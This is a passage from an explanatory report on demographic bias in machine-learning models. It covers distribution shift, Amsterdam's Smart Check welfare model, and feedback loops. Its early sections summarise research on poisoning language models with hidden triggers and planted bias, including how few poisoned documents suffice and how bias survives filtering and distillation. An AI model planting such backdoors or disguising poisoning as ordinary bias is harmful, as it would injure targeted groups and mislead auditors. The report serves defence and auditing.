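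| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B model, African American English | 1B model, standard English | 3B model, African American English | 3B model, standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | about 4,000 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 40 | about 4,000 | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.84 | 11.50 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
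| 100 | 15,000 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.10 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

In every row, both models gave more toxic replies to African American English. For the smaller model, toxicity rose with the number of poisoned examples in each set of runs, and most of the increase was in replies to that dialect. This supports the idea that a dialect can act as a trigger.

The table gives little support for Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more vulnerable. The 3B model had a gap even without poisoning, and four of its six poisoned versions were less toxic towards African American English than the unpoisoned one. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones, the smaller model scored 66.10 and the larger one 2.43. These results are too erratic to show how the effect depends on the amount of poisoned data or on model size.

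A toxicity score can also miss bias introduced by poisoning. With 50 poisoned examples, the smaller model's score stayed below 1, but GPT-4o, used as a judge, still found racial stereotypes in that model's replies.

It may be easier to train a model to be hostile towards a subject than favourable. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tried to make an older Llama model more negative or more positive about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. The unaltered model scored 0.13 on a negativity scale from 0 to 1. The most effective method raised this to around 0.5 but could lower it only to about 0.10, perhaps because the model was already so positive. The researchers did not test demographic groups, but the same may be true of them, since many assistants are polite about those too.

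### How much poison it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly the same as models get larger. Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. The team, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

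The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest model.

When the team fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. None of these experiments planted a demographic bias, and a subtle prejudice might need more examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and that the largest model in the study was much smaller than today's leading ones.

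Later work shows that planted behaviour can be both durable and narrow. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that behaviour planted during pretraining can survive later training on clean data, grows stronger with model size and does not show up in tests of ability. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 models fine-tuned on data that included 10 poisoned examples, 1% of the total. The planted bias appeared in an average of 38.8% of answers on the targeted task, but in only 0.47% on other tasks. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed within one point of the original, and vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

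Damage without a target follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of a model's training text and measured Δ, the relative worsening of its predictions on clean text. The results roughly fitted

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a are constants that vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 1, adding enough clean text to cut the poisoned share to a tenth would also cut the damage to a tenth. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, similar dilution did almost nothing to weaken the trigger.

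A model can acquire a planted bias without being trained on the poisoned data. Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher" because the student is cheaper to run. Chaudhari and colleagues put 25 poisoned examples among the 10,000 used to fine-tune a teacher, to make it insert advertisements into summaries of product reviews. The teacher inserted them in 69.4% of its answers and the student in 76.9%, and neither did so on other tasks.

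Results varied too much between runs to show that the student was worse than the teacher. The difference was clear in a second version of the attack, which targeted many tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher inserted advertisements 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%. The team also planted other biases, such as always suggesting meat dishes, but none against a demographic group.

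### When poisoned and prejudiced labels are the same

In the hiring example from the previous section, assessors accepted 60 applicants from group A but only 30 from an equally qualified group B. Suppose instead that the assessors were fair and accepted 60 from each group, but an attacker later changed 30 of group B's acceptances to rejections. If these are the same 30 people whom prejudiced assessors would have rejected, the two training files are identical. Models trained on them will have the same gap, and no test of the model or analysis of the file can show whether the assessors or an attacker caused it.

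Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the point exactly:

P(attack | data)/P(prejudice | data) = P(attack)/P(prejudice) × P(data | attack)/P(data | prejudice)

If an attack and ordinary prejudice are equally likely to produce the data, the last fraction is 1, and the data don't change the odds.

The same is true of preference ratings. In the earlier example, raters chose the gentle reply 60% of the time for women. Suppose instead that honest raters had no preference, but an attacker supplied a fifth of the comparisons for women and always chose the gentle reply. The overall share would again be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%, and the reward model would learn the same bias.

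A careless attacker may leave statistical traces. Human assessors probably make more mistakes on borderline applicants, whereas labels flipped at random would include some of the strongest applicants. But an attacker who knows this can flip the borderline cases. Real labels also contain enough errors to hide a good deal of tampering. Kulkarni and colleagues note that doctors disagree with one another, have their own biases, and often rely on error-prone automatic labelling tools.

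Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the data. The most useful is provenance, the record of where each label came from and who changed it. If the assessors' original forms show that they accepted the 30 applicants, someone or something altered the labels afterwards. A faulty import program could have done it, so the next step is to find out which account or process made the change. If the forms show rejections, the assessors made those decisions, but the forms don't show whether any of them meant to sabotage the model.

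Wrong labels concentrated in one source are another clue to deliberate tampering. Thirty wrong rejections spread over 15 assessors suggest a shared prejudice or a bad rule. If 27 of the 30 came from one account, investigators should retrain the model without that account's labels and see whether most of the gap disappears. This concentration would not prove an attack, because one very prejudiced assessor could produce the same result.

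Bias that depends on a trigger can be the strongest sign of deliberate poisoning, but only if the trigger is arbitrary, such as a meaningless string. Ordinary text wouldn't teach a model to become hostile to a group whenever such a string appears, so someone probably trained the model to do it. A reaction to dialect is weak evidence of an attacker, because Hofmann and colleagues found that a single dialect word could bring out racial stereotypes in models that nobody was known to have poisoned.

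The researchers in these studies all poisoned their own models, and none of the studies documents an attacker biasing a system in public use against a demographic group. Ordinary bias is well documented, so it is the better first guess when a gap appears. But the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a successful attack would look like ordinary bias to anyone without the records.

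### Responding to poisoned data

Correcting the labels repairs the damage whether they reflect prejudice or an attacker poisoned them. But an attacker may have changed more than the labels and may still have access, so a suspected attack also calls for a security response.

Before anyone fixes anything, the organisation should preserve the evidence by copying the training data, the weights and the access logs to a place where no one can edit them. Otherwise, a well-meant clean-up could overwrite the only records that investigators could use to tell whether the cause was an attack or prejudice.

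The next step is to isolate the source by accepting no new data from the suspect account, supplier or website and setting aside everything it has already contributed, including examples that look harmless. Removing only the suspicious examples may not work. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a planted behaviour appeared at an average rate of 0.557 in models trained on unfiltered data. The rate was still 0.477 when an AI judge that knew what to look for screened the data first. Rewording all the examples lowered it to 0.359, compared with 0.0025 in models trained on clean data.

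The organisation can then go back to a version of the model trained before the suspect source first contributed data. The last version that passed its tests may already be affected. The chest X-ray models, for example, could have passed a test of overall accuracy while missing pneumonia in one group. If no early enough version exists, developers have to train a new one, either without the suspect data or after experts have relabelled it from the original records.

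Retraining on data from the same source brings the poisoned examples back. Adding clean data may not remove a trigger, since 250 poisoned documents worked about as well in a very large dataset as in a small one. Reweighting can make the problem worse if the poisoned examples are in a dialect that is rare in the data, because giving that dialect more weight also strengthens those examples.

Repairing the poisoned model directly is possible but has drawbacks. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a planted behaviour only slowly. Das and colleagues tested two purpose-built methods, one that retrains the model to keep its internal signals steady and another that checks each word against a second, trusted model. Both reduced the planted bias, but each either substantially lowered quality or required a lot of extra computing.

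Finally, investigators should look for other effects of the same attack by testing other groups, trying other wordings of any trigger they have found, and checking any student models that learned from the poisoned one. A clean result is only weak evidence that a model is clean. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that, even when given the task the attacker had targeted, caught only 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the run, and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean ones. Reverting to a version that predates the suspect source is safer than trying to prove that the current one is clean.

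## A change in people or setting after training

A gap between groups can open while a model's weights stay exactly the same, because the cases it receives have changed. Suppose a diagnostic model is right on 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. At launch, 80% of each group's cases are easy, so accuracy for both groups is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

A year later, a clinic for advanced disease starts using the model. Most of its patients belong to group B, and only 30% of that group's cases are now easy. Accuracy for group B falls to

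0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%

Accuracy for group A is still 84%, so the gap is now 15 points. The cause is a distribution shift. An engineer who reran the launch tests would miss it, because neither the weights nor the test cases have changed.

An auditor can weight the cases to check whether their mix explains the gap. Counting each of group B's easy cases 80/30 times and each hard case 20/70 times restores the launch mix, and group B's accuracy returns to 84%. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, recommend weighted comparisons like this alongside unweighted ones. They show that when groups' cases differ, even the best possible model will usually perform better for one group than another. The gap therefore doesn't prove that someone could have built a better model, though group B's patients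 still get more wrong diagnoses.

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) kept a set of census records and predictions fixed, and found that the measured change in a gap between groups still depended on which population the records were weighted to represent.

### What can shift

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, distinguished three kinds of shift:

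- A demographic shift changes who appears in the data, such as the patients' ages.
- A covariate shift changes the features of people who are otherwise alike. A new camera, for example, can make the same skin condition look different.
- A label shift changes how often similar people have the outcome, or how staff decide and record it.

In the opening example, the features of group B's cases shifted. If the only change had been more people from group B coming to the clinic, with the usual mix of easy and hard cases, accuracy for each group would have stayed at 84%. Real shifts often combine all three kinds. A cheaper scanner might produce different images and also bring in patients who could not get a scan before.

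*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) treats unfairness as a problem of distribution shift. In medical images, groups may differ in how a disease looks on a scan, how common it is, or how accurately people labelled it, and each difference may need a different fix. As with prejudiced and poisoned labels, one cannot tell from the data alone which explanation is right.

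### Which fairness measures survive

A model that was fair in one place may not be fair in another, depending on how fairness is measured and what has changed. For each measure, Schrouff and colleagues list a condition for fairness to carry over. In these conditions, V stands for the model's inputs, Y for the true outcome and A for the group.

| Measure | What must be the same in both settings |
|---|---|
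| Error rate for people with the same inputs | P(Y given V): people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome |
| Selection-rate gap | P(V given A): each group's inputs have the same distribution |
| Gaps in false positive and false negative rates | P(V given Y and A): within each group, people with the same outcome have the same distribution of inputs |

A group's average accuracy can fall even when the condition in the top row holds. The condition can hold throughout the opening example, where the model remains as accurate as before on each type of case but group B's average accuracy falls by 15 points.

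Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out what happens when only the base rates change. A disease might become more common in one group, for instance, while its symptoms stay the same. False positive and false negative rates then stay fixed, but the selection rate moves with the base rate p:

Selection rate = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

In the hypothetical risk tool example from the first section, suppose the share of group B who reoffend rises from 30% to 50%, the same share as in group A, and nothing else changes.

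| Measure | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | 44.3% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of flags that prove right | 80% | 80% | 90.3% |

Someone monitoring selection rates would see the gap shrink from 20 points to 5.7 and might conclude that the tool had become fairer, even though a new gap of about ten points had opened in how often its flags prove right. Asiaee and Aryan proved that a useful classifier with equal selection rates will lose that equality when base rates change, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other. In their simulations, the selection-rate gap grew from nearly zero to more than 20 points as base rates changed, while the gap in error rates stayed at about 3 points.

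### Skin conditions in the United States and Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues studied a real case in which fairness did not carry over to a new setting. They trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions, plus an "other" category, from photographs and the patient's age and sex. The 12,024 training cases came from a remote dermatology service in two American states. They then tested the model on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The table gives average accuracy over ten training runs, counting an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions.

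| Age | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| 30 to 44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| 45 to 64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| 65 to 89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |

The largest gap between age groups rose from 1.05 percentage points to 12.86. The gap between skin types was about 6 points in both countries, so skin colour does not seem to explain the change, though few patients had the darkest skin types.

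To find out what had shifted, the researchers drew a causal diagram in which age and sex affect which conditions people get, and all three affect the photographs. They compared the two countries one variable at a time, weighting the patients so that the variable's causes matched. To test for a difference in conditions, for example, they made the distribution of age and sex the same in both countries. Any difference that remained was a direct effect of the setting. Photographs contain too many pixels to compare directly, so they compared the outputs of a model trained to recognise the conditions. They repeated each test on many random samples and corrected for the number of tests. When they compared the American data with itself, the method wrongly reported a shift about 5% of the time, as intended.

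All three kinds of shift were present. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Among patients of the same age and sex, 3 of the 27 categories differed in frequency. The photographs also differed among patients with the same age, sex and condition. The results show which parts of the data changed, but not how much each contributed to the 12.86-point gap. The test also depends on the diagram being correct and cannot detect a shift in anything that wasn't recorded.

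The researchers roughly doubled the training set by adding cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, but a gap of 11.4 points between age groups remained in Colombia.

Correcting the model on its original data could even make bias worse elsewhere. In a separate experiment, Schrouff and colleagues predicted which intensive care patients would stay more than three days. They trained the model on data from general units, then adjusted its predictions to equalise error rates across age groups. The accuracy gap between age groups fell from about 7 points to 0.8 in those units, but rose from about 7 points to 11.4 in the same hospital's cardiac units.

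### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Outside research settings, people diagnosing a biased model may not get the records they need to identify a shift. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been making that choice. Welfare investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found errors.

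It also wanted to avoid another scandal. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after officials, using an algorithm to create risk profiles, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city consulted outside experts and tested for bias. It dropped age as an input after a council of welfare recipients and advocates objected, but the council still wanted the project stopped.

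The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code, and the city ran the journalists' tests on applicants' records. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including assets and previous benefits but not nationality or gender, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which, unlike the false positive rate, divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

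| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city tested this version on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and experts rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that they, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

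The developers then reweighted the training data, making Western applicants with errors count more and non-Western applicants with errors count less, and doing the reverse for applicants without errors. They did not reweight by gender or any other characteristic. The false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

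In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam instead reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

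In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. Some of the team had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city council agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the tool as out of use, but still includes the city's claim from before the pilot that the model treated almost all groups more equally than the existing process did.

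### Why the bias reversed

Lighthouse Reports found the model's decline "difficult to attribute". There are at least five possible explanations, and more than one may be right.

A badly set threshold probably explains the excess of flags. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Asiaee and Aryan give the standard correction for a mismatch like this. If s is the model's score, the corrected probability is

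w₁s / (w₁s + w₀(1 − s))

where w₁ is the new base rate divided by the old one, and w₀ is the same ratio for people without the outcome. With a base rate of 50% in training and 7% in use, w₁ is 0.14, w₀ is 1.86, and a score of 0.56 becomes a probability of only 8.7%. The real figure is uncertain, because caseworkers' flags are not a reliable measure of how many applications contain errors. But a cut-off chosen on the training data could easily have been far too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it would have cut the number of wrong flags, but the same cut-off applied to everyone, so it does not readily explain why the bias changed direction.

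Overcorrection is an obvious possible explanation for the change of direction, since reweighting raises one group's scores and lowers the other's. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) showed in simulations how reweighting can move errors between groups. When a minority had the higher base rate, reweighting made the model miss an extra 6 percentage points of that group's true cases. These extra misses accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

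However, two facts suggest that overcorrection was not the whole cause in Amsterdam. The reweighted model was close to even when the city tested it before the pilot, so something other than its weights must have differed in the pilot. The gap between men and women also reversed, although the developers had not reweighted by gender.

A shift in the applicants would fit both facts, because the pilot took place more than a year after the earlier applications. But a change in base rates alone would probably have moved the gap the other way. The false positive share equals (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the share of applicants worth investigating and FPR is the false positive rate. The first model's figures imply that p was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants in those data. For the false positive shares to be equal at those base rates, non-Dutch applicants must have had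 the higher false positive rate. If both base rates then fell to the same low level, non-Dutch applicants would again be wrongly flagged more often. A shift could have reversed the bias only if something else also changed, such as the circumstances of honest applicants in one group. Checking this would require individual records, which the city could not share under European privacy law.

The investigators may also have behaved differently. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator decides it was wrong, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. Checks had consequences in the pilot but not in the earlier test. If investigators became more likely to clear Dutch applicants, or less likely to clear others, the measured bias would reverse even if the model and the applicants stayed the same.

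Finally, some of the reversal may be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, a relative difference of 22%. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 18% of the time. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 22% of the women and 18% of the men, the relative difference would be the same, but chance would produce it only about 5% of the time. The journalists also compared applicants by eight characteristics, which made a false alarm more likely.

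The evidence suggests that a low threshold caused the extra flags, but not why the bias reversed. A change in the applicants or the investigators is more plausible than overcorrection alone. The city could run the original, unweighted model on the pilot applications. If that model also wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants, reweighting could not be the main cause. The city could also have the same investigators judge a mixture of old and new applications without knowing which were which.

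### Responding to a shift

The response depends on what has changed, so the first step is to compare recent cases with the training data on who appears, what their features are and how often they have the outcome. The comparison has to cover each group separately. *dashi* (2026), which describes software for detecting shifts over time, warns that a model's errors can change while its overall scores still look acceptable. Frequent checks produce false alarms, and *KAISEN* (2026), an audit method for clinical risk models, accounts for the burden of those alarms when assessing drift.

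If only the base rates have changed, it may be enough to recalibrate the model by adjusting its scores or cut-offs without retraining it. Asiaee and Aryan's method estimates each group's new base rate from the model's scores on local cases, so it requires no new outcome labels. On a standard dataset of American incomes, it cut the selection-rate gap from 18.9 points to 1.3, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. But the method requires data on each person's group, and in a simulation it raised the gap in error rates from about 3 points to 15.

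Recalibration can also help as economic conditions change. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), racial gaps in lending decisions varied from year to year and changed most during a simulated recession. Recalibrating by group reduced the selection-rate gap by an average of about 2.6 points without making the model worse at ranking borrowers.

When the features or their relationship to the outcome have changed, developers usually need labelled cases from the new setting. They can fine-tune the model on some of these and test it on the rest. Schrouff and colleagues suggest collecting such data before launch from the places where the model is likely to be used, and first running the model there without letting it influence decisions. If staff in the new setting label cases differently, someone has to relabel a sample under a single rule, or the model will learn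 to label cases as they do. In the opening example, the developers need more hard cases from both groups, because the model performs equally badly on hard cases from either group.

Rebalancing the old data may not help, because they contain little information about the new setting. The intensive care model became less fair in the cardiac units after researchers made it fairer in the general ones. Hiding the group from the model also has limits. Jones and Glocker proved that when training and test data have the same distribution, a model can't discard group information it would otherwise have used without also losing information about the outcome. Hiding the group can therefore be harmless only if the link between group and outcome in the training data is absent where people use the model.

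Until a repair has passed local tests, the operator can restrict the model to the people and places for which it still works. The skin model might continue to assist with younger patients while specialists see older ones. If the harm is serious and the operator can't measure it group by group, withdrawing the model is safer. The operator should also check whatever replaces it. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

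## Fine-tuning on the results of the model's own use

Developers often fine-tune a model on records of its use. If the model's outputs helped create those records, a bias in one version can pass into the next. This feedback loop starts from an existing bias, usually a skew in the original training data, and may preserve, shrink or enlarge it.

A model's outputs can return to its training in three ways:

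- Through its own text or labels. The model writes text or labels examples, people publish or store the results, developers collect them as training data, and the next version learns to imitate them.
- Through users' ratings. Users say which answers they prefer, developers train the next version to give more answers like those, and users then rate that version's answers.
- Through people's decisions. The model recommends something, a person decides with the recommendation in view, the organisation records the decision as the correct answer, and the next version learns from it.

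### When a gap grows and when it fades

Take the CV screener from the first section, which recommends 40% of candidates with one set of names and 30% of the same candidates with another. Suppose the recruiters have no bias of their own. They follow the screener in a share c of cases and use their own judgement in the rest, so if the screener's gap is g, the gap in their decisions is c × g. The developers then train a new screener on those decisions. It may copy the gap exactly or exaggerate it by some factor a, which gives

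next gap = a × c × current gap

If the recruiters follow the screener 80% of the time and training copies their decisions exactly, a ten-point gap shrinks to 8 points after one round of training and 6.4 after two. If training also exaggerates the gap by half, each round multiplies it by 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, so it grows to 12 points and then 14.4. When a model trains only on its own output, no independent recruiters dilute the bias. Exact copying then keeps the gap at ten points indefinitely, and any exaggeration makes it grow. Much of the research on feedback loops is in effect about how much training exaggerates the gap.

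### Training on the model's own labels and text

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) explains why a model might exaggerate the biases in its data. It uses the hypothetical example of a program that tags photos. Some users keep the program's tags, others write their own, and the developers later train the next version on all the tagged photos.

Suppose 300 training photos show women but don't reveal whether they are nurses or doctors. The people who posted them labelled 200 as nurses and 100 as doctors. A model that always picks the likelier label will label every such woman a nurse, since that makes the fewest mistakes. After its labels for 100 new photos of this kind are added to the training data, 300 of the 400 labels are "nurse", and the share has risen from 67% to 75%. A model that instead samples its labels, choosing "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time, adds about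 67 nurses and 33 doctors, and the share stays at about 67%.

New labels from people limit the damage. If people tag half of the new photos, in the same proportions as before, the share of nurses in the data drifts towards 83%, halfway between 67% and 100%. If they tag only a fifth, the share drifts towards 93%.

Taori and Hashimoto proved a general limit of this kind:

Amplification ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

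Amplification is the difference between the bias in the latest model's outputs and the bias in the original human-labelled data. In each round, people label m new examples and the model labels k. The calibration error, δ, is the largest possible difference between the average bias of a newly trained model's outputs and the bias in its training data. The proof uses the value of δ for the first dataset.

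Suppose δ is 2 percentage points. If people label 1,000 new examples per round and the model labels 4,000, the factor is 5 and the bias can grow by at most 10 points. If people and the model each label 2,500, the factor is 2 and the limit is 4 points. These limits hold for any number of rounds. Without new human labels, m is zero and the formula sets no limit. The formula assumes that people keep labelling as they did at the start, that the kinds of photos stay the same, and that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

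In tests on a collection of small images, half of which showed dogs, the share that the model labeled as dogs rose over 90 rounds by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points, respectively, because the dataset was growing, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have thought the updates were working well.

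The results were worse for photos of activities such as cooking. In the categories studied, about 70% of the people in the original data were women, but the first model already labelled 90% as women. With δ at about 20 points, the formula allowed growth of 100 or 40 points, which was not a useful limit because the share could rise only 30 points above the original 70%. After 16 rounds, it had reached 97% with heavier use of model labels and 95% with lighter use. Most of the exaggeration therefore came from the first training run, and the loop added five to seven points. In activities where men were the majority, the labels became more male, so a count across all activities could have looked balanced.

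How a language model chooses its words also affects what happens when it is trained on its own output. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, complete sentences and then trained it on the results. When it sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks in a completion, which they used as a measure of repetition, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable sentence, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula predicted. The share of toxic completions did not rise under either method, and it fell from 14.5% to 11.5% when the model used search.

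More recent experiments suggest that training language models on their own text usually doesn't strengthen the traits it expresses. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a low opinion of humanity, by fine-tuning them on a small set of examples. They had each model write new text, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that text, and repeated the cycle. A second language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The trait grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of 270 runs that used free-form documents. In most of the others, it stayed level or faded.

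Growth was also hard to reproduce in a related set of runs that used chat answers. In one case, adding two examples to the original 24 turned growth into decline. When the researchers repeated that kind of run ten times with different random choices, the trait never grew again, although another trait grew in five of ten repeats. Models whose traits grew tended to lose the ability to write sensibly, and one very optimistic model ended up producing little but emojis.

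These results are only partly reassuring about demographic bias, because none of the seven traits concerned a demographic group. Roe and colleagues also measured each trait's average strength, which can stay the same while the gap between the answers two groups receive grows. For example, answers could become warmer for men and colder for women. In hiring, a gap that grew from 10 to 20 points would be serious, but a test that counts only increases of at least 15 points would miss it. The model's writing might not get worse, so developers might have no other warning. Roe and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which GPT-2's political bias did grow as it trained repeatedly on its own political articles.

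Filtering out biased text may not stop a trait from passing to the next version. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that models can pass on traits through data that never mention them. In one experiment, a model that favoured owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to favour owls too. This happened only when both models had the same starting point. Successive versions in a feedback loop often share one, so an engineer who deletes every prejudiced sentence from a model's output can't assume that the rest is harmless. But a liking for owls is a simple trait, and the experiment does not show how easily a prejudice against a group would spread this way.

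### Training on users' ratings

Ratings can push a model further in the same direction with every update, even if the raters' preferences never change. In an earlier example, raters chose a gentle reply over a stern one 60% of the time when the user was a woman, and had no preference when the user was a man. Suppose the model starts by giving each reply half the time, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a gentle reply to a woman by 60/40, or 1.5.

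| Round | Gentle replies to women, training continued from the latest version | Gentle replies to women, training restarted from the original | Gentle replies to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 77% | 60% | 50% |

Continued training widens the gap from 10 points after the first round to 27 after the third, because each round adds the same preference to a model already trained on it. Restarting from the original model applies the preference only once.

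Roe and colleagues found much the same pattern using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest version of the model and the rejected ones from the original. Traits grew under a wide range of settings when training continued from the latest version, but mostly stopped growing when each cycle restarted from the original. In the one exception, the growth ended after the second cycle.

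The writing also stayed more coherent than in the runs without preferences, although sentences became much shorter. A model could therefore become much more biased and still seem to work. However, the experiment assumed that users always prefer the newest version's answers, which real users may not. It also doesn't prove that training on preferences is in itself more dangerous than imitating text, because the imitation runs normally restarted from the original model in every cycle, which may explain much of the difference.

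The effect of ratings also depends on who gives them. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, drew on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. To see what would happen if each model learned from its own audience, they made two copies of a model and trained one on simulated ratings from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on simulated ratings from a 90% Republican audience.

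The two copies later answered 12% to 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree differently, depending on the model family. The average difference was in the expected political direction in all five runs for each family. Some of the other differences may have been random, since the researchers did not train two copies on the same audience for comparison. In a small model, raising the number of simulated raters per question from 10 to 50 increased disagreement between the copies from 20.6% to 32.9%, although the raters' views were no more extreme. When the researchers also simulated the full loop, in which users choose models and models learn from their users, the models moved further apart.

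Political parties aren't demographic groups, and a 90/10 split is deliberately extreme. But the same thing could happen if, for example, older people stopped using an assistant and its ratings came mostly from the young. In another experiment, closer to the problem of a gap within one model, the team trained models on an even mix of Democratic and Republican preferences, with the user's party stated in every example. Mistral-7B gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19% to 24% of new questions, while a smaller Qwen model did so for 3% to 4%. These results, each from a single training run, suggest that equal numbers of raters from each group will not always prevent a gap, because a model can learn to give each group what it prefers.

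### Training on decisions the model influenced

In the University of Washington hiring experiment described earlier, the people making the final decisions mostly did not correct the biased model. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji note in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) that participants matched a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. In the formula above, c was close to 1 for a moderate bias and smaller for an extreme one. People may therefore stop a gap from growing without limit, but only after it has become large enough to notice.

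Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that such decisions feed back into training data and make each generation of models more biased than the last. This loop is plausible, but the hiring experiment did not retrain a model on the participants' choices. In the name tests by Gao and colleagues, none of the later models shared GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names, so bias need not increase with each generation. The tests don't rule out a loop, because developers changed many other things between those models.

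A loop can also arise when the model's outputs determine which cases people examine. Suppose a benefits office serves two groups of 1,000 claimants, and 10% of each group's claims contain errors. In the first year, staff check 50 claims from group A and 100 from group B. They find 5 errors in group A's claims and 10 in group B's.

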